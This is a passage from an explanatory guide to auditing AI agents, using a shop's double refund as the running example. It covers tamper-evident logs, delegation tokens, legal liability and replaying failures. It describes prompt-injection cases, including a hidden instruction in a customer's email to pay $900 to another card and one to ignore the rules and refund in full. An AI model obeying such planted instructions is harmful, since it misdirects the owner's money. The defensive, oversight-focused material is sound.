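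After every 100 events, Agent Flight Recorder publishes a hash on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain. Its researchers estimate that this costs $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. The shop's 500,000 monthly records would therefore cost about $11.50 on the cheap network, though fees fluctuate. The researchers recommend this method mainly for parties that haven't agreed on a neutral intermediary. A shop and an auditor who already trust each other can send the hashes by email instead.

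The shop could also keep two logs, and show the customer a log with one payment and the auditor a log with two. Each log's hash chain would be valid on its own, but the customer and auditor could discover the difference by comparing their latest hashes or by checking both logs against the same published hash. In the researchers' tests, checking the chain alone detected none of ten split logs of this kind, while checking against published hashes detected all ten.

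### Missing ends and missing events

If someone deletes the last of three records, the first two still form a valid chain. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a logging format in which each session ends with a closing record that contains the number of records and a combined hash. If the agent crashes before writing one, a monitoring program should add a substitute. Someone who cuts off the end of a log could therefore pretend that the agent crashed, so an investigator should check any session with a substitute closing record against other evidence. An outside party who holds the latest hash and record number can expose the deletion directly.

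Numbering events also helps to reveal missing ones, but only if each event gets its number before it could go missing. Suppose the harness numbers each payment request as the model makes it. If the log contains requests 41 and 43 but not 42, a request is missing. If the recorder instead assigns numbers only as it writes, an event that it skips leaves no gap. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) suggests that gaps in the numbering would reveal suppression even by compromised recording software, but this is true only if the software drops a record after numbering it.

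A log can also miss an event because the software crashes before recording it. For payments by high-risk systems, Sharif's format requires one record before the payment and another afterwards. If the harness crashes in between, only the first record exists, and an investigator knows that a payment may have happened.

The best check for missing payments is reconciliation, or comparing the log with records that someone else holds. The shop should match each payment in the bank's ledger to a log entry, and each log entry to a bank payment. Comparing totals is not enough, because a missing $450 payment and a false $450 entry would cancel out. *Mandato* (2026) defines a useful measure, the share of calls received by an outside service that have a matching log record. Its target is 100%, and its planned tests include restarting the recording software partway through. The shop should also aim for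 100%, since a log with 9,999 of 10,000 payments could be missing the one in dispute.

Reconciliation works only for actions that leave a record elsewhere. If the agent reads a customer's file and does nothing with it, the bank's ledger won't show that. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes a monitor for agents on supercomputers that observes their requests to the operating system, so it doesn't depend on what the agents log. But Zhang (2026) points out in *Right to History* that monitoring at this level can't relate those requests to the agent's higher-level actions. The monitor might record that the harness contacted the payment service but not that the agent refunded $450.

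Agent Flight Recorder explicitly does not aim for completeness. If an action bypasses the recorder, as a goodwill credit from a separate tool might, the log can omit it and still pass every integrity check.

### Merkle trees

To check one refund against the latest hash in a chain, an auditor has to work through every later record. A Merkle tree makes this much quicker by combining hashes in pairs. For four records, the calculation is:

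```
h1 = hash(record 1)     h2 = hash(record 2)
h3 = hash(record 3)     h4 = hash(record 4)

h12 = hash(h1, h2)      h34 = hash(h3, h4)

root = hash(h12, h34)
```

Suppose the auditor holds the root, and the shop wants to prove to a customer that record 2 is in the log. The shop gives the customer only record 2, h1 and h34, so the customer doesn't see other customers' refunds. The customer calculates h2 from the record, h12 from h1 and h2, and the root from h12 and h34, then compares the result with the auditor's copy.

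A proof for a log of four records requires two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of a million records needs about 20 hashes, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof is 640 bytes. Zhang reports proofs of 448 bytes, or 14 hashes, for a log of 10,000 agent actions.

With a second kind of proof, a short list of hashes, the shop can show an auditor who kept yesterday's root that it has only added records to the end of the log since then. Neither proof shows that the log is complete. The customer can confirm that one payment is in the tree without learning whether the shop left another out.

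A Merkle tree also needs an outside copy of its root. Zhang's system is for people who run agents on their own computers. It doesn't defend against someone with full administrator access, who could rebuild the tree, and the owner of a personal computer usually has that access. The owner may therefore be satisfied with the log, but it won't prove to a bank or a court that the owner hasn't altered it.

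### Trusted timestamps

The shop could set its clock back and write an approval on Tuesday that appears to date from Monday. A timestamp authority makes this harder. The shop sends it the hash of a record, and the authority signs the hash together with the current time. The signature proves that the record existed by then. An approval written on Tuesday can't get Monday's timestamp unless the authority makes a mistake or cooperates in the fraud.

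A timestamping authority sees only a hash of a record, so it can't check whether the record is true. A false payment approval written on Monday would still get a genuine Monday timestamp. Sharif estimates that each timestamp request takes 50 to 200 milliseconds and recommends batching records. One timestamp on the root of a Merkle tree covers every record in the tree.

### Evidence of which program ran

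A signature shows which key signed a record but not which program used the key. A replacement harness that hid failed payments could sign its records with the same key. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) proposes linking agent records to hardware attestation, a statement from a security chip about the software on a computer.

As the computer starts, it hashes each component before loading it and adds the hash to a register in the chip. The chip then uses its own key to sign a statement containing the register's contents and a fresh random number from a separate verifier. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an earlier statement. The verifier compares the register's contents with the values expected for the approved software. In Sokolov's design, the signed statement also includes a hash of the agent's result.

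In Sokolov's four test cases, the verifier accepted a correct, fresh statement, reported a mismatch when the code representing the model changed, and rejected both an old statement and a false result attached to a genuine statement. Sokolov simulated the chip in software and used a made-up code in place of a real model's hash, so the tests show that the steps work together but not that they would withstand an attack on real hardware.

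Attestation would also be of little use for checking a model that the shop rents, because the shop's own chip can measure the harness but not the software on the supplier's computers. Nor would it reveal a fault in the approved harness, such as one that sends payments twice, because it confirms only that the approved harness was running.

| Method | What it can reveal | What the reader has to trust |
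|---|---|---|
| Hash chain alone | Changes by someone who doesn't rebuild the later records | Everyone who can rewrite the log |
| Signature | Changes by anyone without the key | Whoever controls the key |
| Hash held by an outside party | Changes to anything that the hash covers | The outside party's honesty and its copy of the hash |
| Hash on a public blockchain | The same | That the network stays available and nobody can rewrite it |
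| Trusted timestamp | Records created later than they claim | The timestamp authority |
| Hardware attestation | Software that differs from the approved version | The chip maker, the verifier and the list of expected values |
| Reconciliation with the bank | Payments missing from the log, and false entries in it | The bank's ledger |

### False entries in an intact log

All the methods in the table except reconciliation protect whatever the recorder wrote, true or false. A hash chain would preserve the false note described earlier about a finance chief's approval, and a signature would confirm where the note came from. Emirdag therefore defines evidence as covering what the operator recorded and whether anyone has altered it, not whether the recorded action was correct or legal.

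As with checks on the refund rule, the shop can reduce this risk by taking each fact from the system that holds it. *Agent Flight Recorder* recommends that an approval carry a signature linking the approver to the specific action, so that the agent can't create an approval just by writing "approved".

### The cost of protection

The published times aren't directly comparable, because they cover different work:

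| Measurement | What it includes | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logging, in the Agent Flight Recorder tests | Writing a plain log entry | 20 microseconds |
| Agent Flight Recorder | Structured entries, a hash chain and Merkle trees | 48 microseconds |
| Aegis | Extracting text from a tool call, sending it to a checking program, classifying it and applying policies | 8.3 milliseconds |

Recording an event with this protection takes 48 microseconds in total, about 28 more than ordinary logging. Entries grow from 272 bytes to 512. Once every 100 events, the system also takes about 30 milliseconds to prepare and sign a blockchain entry, although it could do this in the background. Most of the tests used artificial events. On 38 events from real coding runs, the system took about 14 microseconds longer than ordinary logging.

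Aegis keeps a signed hash chain and also blocks dangerous tool calls. In *AEGIS*, Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) measured its speed over 1,000 calls on a local installation, and 99% took less than 23.1 milliseconds. They don't list signing or hashing among the steps they timed, so most of the 8.3 milliseconds they measured probably comes from checking the calls. *Governed MCP* (2026) builds similar checks into an operating system's core, and adding a decision to a hash chain there took 0.73 microseconds.

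None of these delays would matter to a refund agent. Yuan and colleagues put a typical model response at 1 to 30 seconds, while 50 protected records would add about 2.4 milliseconds to a case. A supplier can't reasonably use the time hashing takes as an excuse for offering only an unprotected log.

### The 2026 Internet-Drafts

The proposals by Sharif and Emirdag are Internet-Drafts, documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Both are individual proposals, not adopted standards. A draft expires after six months unless someone updates or replaces it. Sharif's August version expires on 19 February 2027, and Emirdag's April version had an expiry date of 15 October 2026.

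Sharif's draft sensibly recommends that a component separate from the agent write the records and sign them with its own key, and that someone other than the agent's operator control a second, unchangeable copy. But if the shop runs that component, the shop's incentives still apply, despite the draft's claim that an independent component has no incentive to alter records.

Its rule for deletions is weak. When a customer has a right to erasure, the operator replaces the record with a "tombstone", which states the reason and contains the original record's hash so that checking software will accept the broken link. That hash doesn't cover the tombstone's other details, so the shop could delete the second $450 payment, describe it as a deleted error report, and the chain would still pass the check. An auditor should therefore ask for the erasure request behind each tombstone. *Agent Flight Recorder*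 avoids the problem by storing only a hash of the content in the chain and keeping the full content elsewhere, so deleting the content breaks no links.

The draft is also an unreliable guide to the law. It gives August 2026 as the start date for the EU's obligations for high-risk AI systems, although the EU had postponed them in July. It describes ISO/IEC 24970, the draft standard on logging, as a standard on system life cycles.

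Emirdag proposes that the operator send each signed record to an independent custodian. The custodian checks the record's place in the chain and returns a signed receipt with its number, chain hash and time of admission. The operator must submit each record within 300 seconds of capturing it, but the operator also supplies the capture time, so this rule is better at exposing delays than false capture times. Emirdag acknowledges that the operator and custodian could collude to falsify the evidence. If one company performs both roles, the guarantees no longer hold.

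This proposal builds on *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), which describes a general system for registering signed statements. The IETF published it as a Proposed Standard in June 2026, but it is for supply chains in general, and its status as a standard doesn't extend to the proposals about agents that build on it.

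There are many such proposals. *Agent Action Receipts* (Sahu, 2026) compares at least five others and adds its own, and *Agent Auditing Architecture* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) combines hardware attestation with outside registration. The shop can use these drafts as checklists. If a supplier claims to follow one, the shop should ask which version. The August version of Sharif's draft requires a field that the March version did not have, so a log that followed the March version would fail under the August one.

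### Custody after an incident

Once the shop learns of the double payment, its own staff can destroy evidence while trying to fix the problem, for example by restarting the harness, correcting the ledger or clearing the agent's memory. The shop should first suspend the agent and all routine deletion, including the deletion of encryption keys. If it keeps the hashes but loses the content or the keys, it can still prove that a record existed, but nobody will be able to read the record.

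It should then copy the trace, the agent's memory, the approvals, the error reports and the software versions, and calculate a hash of the copy. From then on, a custody log should account for everyone who handles the evidence:

| Time | Who | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 14:10 | Engineer | Suspended the agent and routine deletion |
| Monday 14:25 | Engineer and finance manager | Copied the records and calculated the hash |
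| Monday 14:40 | Finance manager | Sent the hash to the auditor, and asked the payment firm and model company to preserve their records |
| Tuesday 09:15 | Investigator | Checked the hash and opened a working copy |

The investigator works on a copy so that the original stays untouched. If the hash chain is broken, nobody should repair it, even if the cause appears to be a crash. Sharif recommends preserving both the broken chain and any recovered data, and recording where the break occurred.

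An outside investigator may not need every customer's messages. *Agent Flight Recorder* describes a system that can encrypt each event with its own key, so the shop can disclose three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest. This works only while disclosure is voluntary. If a court orders the shop to hand over the key for a whole batch, the recipient can read every event in it.

The shop also shouldn't choose the three events, since it could leave out an embarrassing one. The time and tool name of each event remain unencrypted, so the auditor can choose from the full list. To investigate the double payment, the auditor would want both payments and everything logged in the nine seconds between them.

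## Tying an action to an agent and to whoever answers for it

So far one agent has handled the whole refund. Suppose the shop now divides the job. An employee approves the $450, and a support agent talking to the customer passes the task to a payment agent, which calls the payment service. The payment service deals only with the payment agent, so its log may be complete and unaltered but still not show who started the payment or for whom.

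### Shared accounts and borrowed logins

What the log shows depends on how the payment agent logs in.

| The payment agent's login | What the payment service records | What an investigator can't tell from it |
|---|---|---|
| One account for all the shop's software | The shop's software paid $450, twice. | Which program asked, and on whose behalf |
| The employee's own login | Employee 12 paid $450, twice. | Whether the employee or an agent acted |
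| Its own identity, with the chain attached | The payment agent paid $450 twice, for the support agent, for employee 12. | Whether the employee approved the second payment |

*AI Identity* (2026) explains why the first two arrangements are common. Most online services control access with OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing their password. OAuth works best when the person is present, but agents often act long after the person has left and call several services in one task. To get around this, developers let the agent reuse the person's access token (the digital pass OAuth issues) or give it a permanent key with broad powers.

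A shared account leaves a gap in the evidence about who paid the customer twice. A borrowed login is worse for the employee because it creates false evidence that they did it. The employee would then have to disprove a record that looks reliable, as the subpostmasters did.

### Separate identities and short-lived credentials

The first remedy is to give each agent its own identity. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes SPIFFE, an existing standard that gives each running program a cryptographic identity and replaces its credentials automatically. The payment agent can then prove to the payment service which program it is, without using anyone's password.

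Automatic replacement lets the shop use short-lived credentials. If a credential lasts ten minutes, a thief who copies it at 10:00 can't use it at 10:11. A thief who copied a permanent key in March could still use it to make a payment in October, and the log would name the payment agent. Short-lived credentials limit the damage from a theft and make the name in the log more believable.

An identity doesn't show whom the agent is acting for. For that, the agents need delegation tokens, which they can get through a procedure called token exchange:

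1. The employee logs in, and the shop's authorisation server issues the support agent a token that names the employee.
2. The support agent passes the task and this token to the payment agent.
3. The payment agent sends the server the token and proof of its own identity, and asks for a new token to use with the payment service.
4. The server checks both and issues a token that names the employee, the payment agent as the current actor, and the support agent as an earlier one.
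5. The payment service checks the new token and records the names with the payment.

Accounts of step 4 disagree. *AIP* (2026) states that the new token has no record of the original chain, while *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that the standard has nested fields to record that chain. Both can be true in practice because the fields are optional, so the shop should check a real token from its own server before relying on the chain.

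### Narrower permission at each hand-over

Each hand-over should pass on less power than the giver holds:

| Holder | Permission |
|---|---|
| Employee | Approve refunds of up to $1,000 on any case |
| Support agent | Arrange a refund of up to $450 on this case, until 11:00 |
| Payment agent | Pay $450 to the card on this order, once, until 10:15 |

Suppose the customer's email contains a hidden instruction to pay $900 to a different card, and the support agent follows it. The support agent can't pass on a permission it never had, so the payment service rejects the payment. Narrow permissions also make better evidence, because if the payment agent held the employee's full powers, a $900 payment would be within its permission and an investigator would have to work out what the employee meant.

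Recording a chain of delegation does not limit the permissions passed along it. In ordinary token exchange, a program can request any permission, and *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* warns that it may receive more than an earlier agent in the chain held. The safer design checks at every hand-over that the new permission is a subset of the old one.

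Some tokens build this check into their mathematics. With a macaroon, a type of token that Google researchers introduced in 2014, any holder can add a restriction but nobody can remove one. The shop's server starts with a secret and computes a keyed hash, which is a hash that depends on a key as well as on the text:

```
s0 = keyed hash(secret, "refunds")
s1 = keyed hash(s0, "this case only")
s2 = keyed hash(s1, "at most $450")
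```

The support agent gives the payment agent the list of restrictions and s2, but not s1. The payment agent can add a further restriction, using s2 as the key. To drop the $450 limit, it would need s1, which it can't work out from s2. The payment service, which knows the secret, repeats the calculation and compares the results. Anyone who can check a macaroon this way can also create one, so the method suits a single company better than a chain of companies.

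Narrowing permissions has other limits. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that a model may choose the initial permissions, and if it chooses badly, cryptography can only keep them from expanding. *AI Identity* adds that services describe permissions in different vocabularies, so software often can't tell whether one permission is narrower than another. Narrowing also doesn't catch actions that are acceptable individually but not together. Three refunds of $150 may each be within the agent's limit, and stopping the third requires a record of the first two.

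### Counting the uses of an approval

The gate described earlier refuses approval A7 the second time because A7 is on its list of used approvals. That works only if the second request cites A7. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a duplicate request can arrive under a new number. A user confirms one transfer of $500, and the issuer creates a token that works once. The transfer succeeds, but the reply gets lost, so the agent asks again. Because the first token has been used, the issuer creates another. The agent then transfers a second $500 on the same approval without reusing a token.

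Uses therefore have to be counted against the person's decision. In the researchers' design, the issuer keeps one permanent record for each pair of an action and a confirmation, along with the number of uses allowed. If the agent asks again, it gets the existing record instead of a new token. The issuer marks a use as "prepared" before anyone contacts the payment service, so two copies of the agent can't both start the payment. If a reply is lost, the agent retries with the same reference number.

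Xu and colleagues gave models from three families 282 high-risk actions and made the outcome of each uncertain. The agents repeated the request in 39.8% of 10,152 runs. The rate was 58% after a lost reply, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result, and 24% after a restart or a hand-over to another agent. An issuer that tracked only its tokens granted a new one for every repeated request. The results suggest that agents normally repeat requests when in doubt, though these aren't rates for everyday work, where most payments return a clear answer.

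The researchers' design prevented all the duplicates in these tests, but so did an ordinary server database holding the same records, so the shop needs the count but not a special kind of token. It also needs a payment service that recognises a repeated reference number and returns the earlier result, because the issuer can limit how often a payment starts, but only the payment service can stop a retry from moving the money again. When the researchers tested a service that didn't recognise repeated numbers, duplicates came back.

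Two requests for the same payment may also look different, for example "$450" and "450.00 USD". In a test on pairs of equivalent requests, a simple comparison failed to match 13.9%, and rules written for each tool reduced this to 0.9%. If a timeout makes the approval screen reappear and the employee clicks again, the system must also treat the second click as part of the same decision.

### NIST's concept paper

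The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is considering how to apply existing identity standards to agents. Its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposes a demonstration project. The project would explore how access systems can tell agents from people, and would use OAuth and written policies to grant and enforce rights. It would also link particular users to the agents that act for them and record which agent took each action.

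Much of the paper consists of questions, and it doesn't yet tell a shop what to build. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for one task, how to limit an agent's rights when nobody can fully predict what it will need, and how to trace its actions back to a person's authorisation. The project would cover agents inside a business that controls both the agents and the systems they use. It would at first exclude agents from untrusted outside sources, so it would not help the shop when a customer sends their own agent to claim a refund.

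The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In a post based on these comments, NIST warned against returning to outdated security practices and said many of the problems were decades old. It finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse in September and published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* in October (Booth, 2026). NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has also released a summary of the comments and now takes feedback continuously, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"). By mid-November the centre had not yet published a draft project description.

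### Chains that cross companies

The payment service belongs to another company, which can't check the shop's tokens unless the two have arranged it beforehand. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose a way to join the records of several companies. In their Internet-Draft from May 2026, each participant records its own part, and every record carries a shared trace number and a reference to the event before it. There are four types of record:

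| Type | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | What people and agents told each other | The employee approves $450. |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, and its limits | The support agent lets the payment agent pay $450 until 10:15. |
| Authorisation transition | A change in what an agent may do | The approval expires or the employee withdraws it. |
| Action | What happened where the action took effect | The payment service transfers $450. |

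An investigator can read the authorisation transitions in order to see what the payment agent was allowed to do at 10:00:09, when the second payment went out. The payment service records the request it received, so the investigator doesn't have to rely on the agent's own record. No participant may remove or reorder the earlier names in the chain.

Passing the chain along also reveals information. The payment firm could learn which employees and agents took part and how the shop organises its work, and a permanent trace number could let companies link a customer's activity across services. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest that the shop replace the chain with a meaningless code at the company boundary and keep the key. This protects privacy, but an investigator at the payment firm must rely on the shop to say who was behind the payment. The shop could reduce that dependence by agreeing in its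 contract to reveal the names in a dispute, and by leaving a copy of the key with a third party.

China has a related system for linking agents to their owners. According to Shah and Kathrotia, two public agencies each hold part of the link, so identifying an owner requires a separate legal order to each.

The draft doesn't solve cases where a service refuses to record what happened or where all the operators collude. The May version expired on 19 November 2026.

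### Marks hidden in an agent's text

Sometimes only the text survives, for instance when someone pastes several agents' work into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests a method called implicit execution tracing, which hides each agent's identity in its choice of words. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or part of a word, according to a list of probabilities. The method shifts these probabilities slightly, using a secret key for each agent. An auditor who holds all the keys scores each stretch of the text against every key and looks for places where the best match changes.

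The test conversations involved four to six agents. The marks correctly attributed 82% to 87% of the text, a modest improvement over the 74% to 84% achieved with older marking methods. Ordinary language models given only the text attributed at most 32% correctly. The marks had no significant effect on the agents' accuracy at arithmetic and school mathematics problems.

Figures were much lower in a second, harder test, which involved finding the agent responsible for a failure. With the agents' names removed from the transcripts, the method led to the right agent in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases, compared with 0% to 4.2% without the marks. Even with the names left in, the figure was only 33% to 54%, so much of the difficulty lies in diagnosing the failure.

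The marks would be little help with the double payment. A request to pay $450 contains too few words to carry a reliable pattern, and a shop that rents its model may not be able to adjust the probabilities. The method also assumes that every agent cooperates. Heavy rewriting weakens the marks, and Nian and colleagues did not test the method against forgery. The marks could be a useful backup to a log for a long complaint report that several agents wrote together.

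### Whose act it is in law

Even a perfect chain leaves legal questions open. The payment agent sent the second $450 without anyone's authorisation, and the shop has lost the money unless it can recover it from the customer or a supplier. The party that performed an act, the party that authorised it and the party liable for it can therefore differ, and a log is good evidence mainly of the first two.

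Software can't be sued or own money, so a legal claim over what it does has to be brought against a person or company. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so a software agent is not an agent in the legal sense.

The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations' trade-law commission adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach to forming and performing contracts. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome alone doesn't change that. Between the shop and its customer, both refunds would therefore be the shop's acts, whichever agent sent them.

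The customer may still not be entitled to keep both payments. Under another article of the Model Law, the other party can't rely on an action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected. A customer who was owed $450 and received it twice within nine seconds would struggle to claim ignorance. The result might be different if the agent had also promised to refund a delivery charge, because a reasonable customer could believe that promise. The Model Law has no force until a country enacts it, and it leaves any claim by the shop against its supplier to other law.

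In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for what its chatbot told a customer. The chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a ticket after his grandmother's death and claim the bereavement discount later. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow that. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information, which the tribunal member called "a remarkable submission". He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded about C$650 in damages plus interest and fees. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the conversation. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The case is also an imperfect comparison for the refund agent, which moves money, because the chatbot only gave information.

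American courts have since considered software with more power to act. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants allege that Workday's screening software discriminated against them. The judge let them pursue the claim that Workday was the employers' legal agent because the employers had delegated hiring decisions to it. In May 2025 she let an age-discrimination claim proceed on behalf of a large group. These rulings show that a supplier may have to answer alongside the business that uses its software, although neither found Workday liable.

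In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Amazon challenged Perplexity's browser agent, which shopped on Amazon through its users' accounts. In March 2026 a federal judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, finding strong evidence that the agent had its users' permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court soon put the order on hold. If the judge's reasoning survives, an employee who lets an agent use their login can't assume that the company running the service must accept the agent.

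### When no rule for sharing responsibility works

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that in some teams of people and agents, no way of dividing responsibility can be satisfactory. They set four requirements for each type of outcome:

1. Only someone who helped cause the outcome may bear responsibility for it.
2. Nobody's share may exceed the probability with which they could have foreseen the outcome.
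3. At least one participant must bear a significant share.
4. The shares must add up to 100%.

The argument applies to a team with a feedback loop that includes at least one person and one agent. It assumes that each agent partly follows human wishes and partly its own policy, that participants can foresee an outcome only if they affect it, and that the loop settles into a single stable state. It also assumes that some outcomes depend only on members of the loop.

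For each agent, Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply two scores between 0 and 1, one for how far it acts outside human approval and one for how independent its beliefs are. Λ is the lowest result in the loop. They argue that no member can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. For a loop of n members:

```
each share        ≤ 1 − Λ
sum of all shares ≤ n × (1 − Λ)
```

The members' shares of responsibility can't add up to 100% if Λ is greater than 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of members. Suppose the employee and the two refund agents form a loop, and both agents score 0.9 on each measure. Λ is then 0.81, so each member can bear at most 19%. The three shares add up to at most 57%, and at least 43% of the responsibility belongs to nobody. More logging wouldn't help, because the limit comes from the agents' autonomy.

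The refund chain above runs in one direction, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem might apply if the employee approved refunds based on the agents' summaries and the agents learned from what the employee approved.

The published proof sketch also has a weak step, from showing that members have little information about the outcome to concluding that they can't predict it with high probability. If an outcome happens 95% of the time, someone who knows nothing about the agents can still predict it with 95% confidence. The full proof would need to rule out such cases.

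The second requirement is also questionable, even in cases without AI. If a driver takes a 1 in 1,000 risk of injuring someone and does injure them, the requirement would limit the driver's share to 0.1%. Courts instead ask whether a reasonable person would have guarded against that kind of harm, and they can hold the driver fully liable.

Courts can also hold each of several defendants liable for the whole of a loss, so shares of legal responsibility need not add up to 100%. Tibebu and Shemtaga mention this kind of liability as a precedent for the shared forms of accountability they favour. An employer can be liable for an employee's act that it neither took part in nor foresaw. Even if the contributions of the employee and both agents couldn't be separated, a court could hold the shop liable because it chose to use the agents.

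## Finding out why the agent acted as it did

A court may hold the shop liable for the double payment without finding out why it happened, but the shop still needs to know because a faulty restart and a bad instruction need different repairs. An investigator should establish the timeline, find the first departure from the rules and list its possible causes. The investigator should then rerun the agent from just before that departure with one thing changed.

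### The timeline of the double payment

Suppose the records give this sequence, after the investigator has corrected for differences between the clocks:

| Time | Source | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | Approval system | An employee issues approval A7 for one payment of $450. |
| 09:59:58 | Harness | The harness saves a snapshot of the run. |
| 10:00:00 | Payment service | The service pays $450 on A7. |
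| 10:00:01 | Error report | The harness crashes before saving the service's reply. |
| 10:00:06 | Harness | The harness restarts from the snapshot, in which A7 is unused. |
| 10:00:08 | Harness | The model reads a conversation with no payment in it and requests a $450 refund. |
| 10:00:09 | Payment service | The service pays another $450 on A7. |

Nobody could build such a table from the recorded runs that Kekatos and colleagues replayed, since none had timestamps.

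The payment at 10:00:09 is the first action to break the refund rule, but the system had gone wrong three seconds earlier, when the restart made a used approval look unused. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) uses a test for tracing a bad action back to its source. The error began at a step if that step received correct input and produced a wrong output, but if the input was already wrong, the investigator should look earlier. The model's request at 10:00:08 was reasonable given its input, which showed the refund as approved but unpaid. The error therefore began with the restart, which loaded an old snapshot without checking what the payment service had done since.

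Different records would have pointed elsewhere:

| Possible cause | What the records would show | What to change in a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Crash and retry | After a restart, A7 is unused and the first payment is missing from the model's input. | Put the payment back, or mark A7 as used. |
| Misleading message | The payment service reported a failure although the money had moved. | Replace the message with a correct one. |
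| Bad instruction | The prompt tells the agent to pay again if it gets no confirmation. | Remove the instruction. |
| The model's own choice | The input contains the first payment and the rule of one payment per approval, but the model requests another. | Change nothing and see how often it happens, then try another model. |

When an agent makes a wrong payment, the step that needs repair often comes before the payment itself. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer's message with a hidden instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order and decides to pay before it calls the payment tool, and then it writes a polite confirmation.

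### Reruns with one change

To test the crash explanation, the investigator restores the state at 10:00:06 on a copy of the system, connected to a test version of the payment service. Suppose 100 reruns of each version give these results:

| Version | Model requests another payment | Service pays again |
|---|---|---|
| Everything as it was | 97 | 97 |
| First payment added to the conversation | 0 | 0 |
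| A7 marked as used, conversation unchanged | 96 | 0 |

The gap in the conversation led the model to send the request again, and the unused approval let it through. The double payment happened only because both faults were present, so fixing either would have prevented it.

To divide the blame between the two faults, Shah uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory. The calculation starts with both faults repaired and brings them back one at a time. The double payment occurs only when the second fault returns, so that fault takes all the blame for that order. Averaging over the two possible orders gives each fault half. In a simulated case of this kind, where the correct answer was an equal split, Shah's software gave the two faulty steps 0.44 and 0.45 and an irrelevant step about zero.

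Changing one thing at a time can mislead an investigator if either of two faults would have been enough alone. Suppose the service had also sent a false failure message, and the prompt told the agent to pay again whenever it lacked a confirmation number. The agent would still pay again if the investigator corrected the message without supplying a number, or removed the instruction but left the message. The investigator might then wrongly conclude that neither fault caused the repeat payment. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026) therefore searches for the smallest sets of events that have to be repaired together.

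A rerun may also succeed for reasons unrelated to the change. Canale and Soulis (2026) studied this in *ReplayRCA*, using a simulated back office where agents handled refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. They asked 13 models to correct each of 62 failed runs by replacing a single action. Their software tested each correction five times, restoring the state before that action, making the replacement and letting the original agent continue. It then did the same with the agent's original action, as a placebo.

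The placebo matters because agents often recover by luck. When the software restarted runs at a random step without changing anything, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Corrections by Grok 4.7, the highest-scoring model, raised the success rate 51.3 percentage points above the placebo's, though the researchers found no reliable differences between the 13 models. There were five runs that no model repaired.

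One of their cases shows why five reruns are rarely enough. An agent had issued a series of refunds but sent the customer an incomplete email. For most of the models that proposed a better email, the run with that email succeeded five times out of five, compared with one time out of five for the placebo. If the email made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 5% of the time. Two models' emails succeeded only four times out of five, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 21% of the time. A split of 80 out of 100 against 20 out of 100 would almost never occur by chance.

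Rare choices take even more reruns to reproduce. If the model makes a second payment once in 500 tries on exactly the same input, there is about an 82% chance that 100 reruns will show none. Failing to reproduce the payment would not rule out the model as the cause, because the trace would still show that it happened once.

Redoing an early step also lets the agent decide differently at every later step, so a harmless early step can seem important. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which a new decision still changes the outcome. Canale and Soulis point out that a correction can work without identifying the original cause. For example, having an employee check the ledger before every payment would have prevented the double payment whatever caused it.

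### Why a rerun may differ from the original

Because a language model's choice of words is partly random, the same input can lead to different actions. Setting the model's "temperature" to zero makes it pick the most likely word every time, but Shah notes that hosted models still vary. The supplier's computers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can slightly change the rounding in the calculations. The supplier may also have replaced the model since the incident, in which case a rerun tests a different agent.

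Hidden state is harder to notice. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) took snapshots of a test environment in 24 states and restored them. The environment's tools failed at random, and a fixed program replaced the model. The restored copies had the same hashes as the saved states, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

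The mismatch came from the random number generator, which produces a fixed sequence from a starting value. The snapshots did not record how far along that sequence the original run had got. Five copies of each snapshot always agreed with one another, so an investigator who compared only the copies would have thought the restoration was perfect. Checking final results would not have revealed the mismatch either, because the program retried failed calls and still finished its tasks. Once the researchers saved and restored the generator's position, every copy matched the original.

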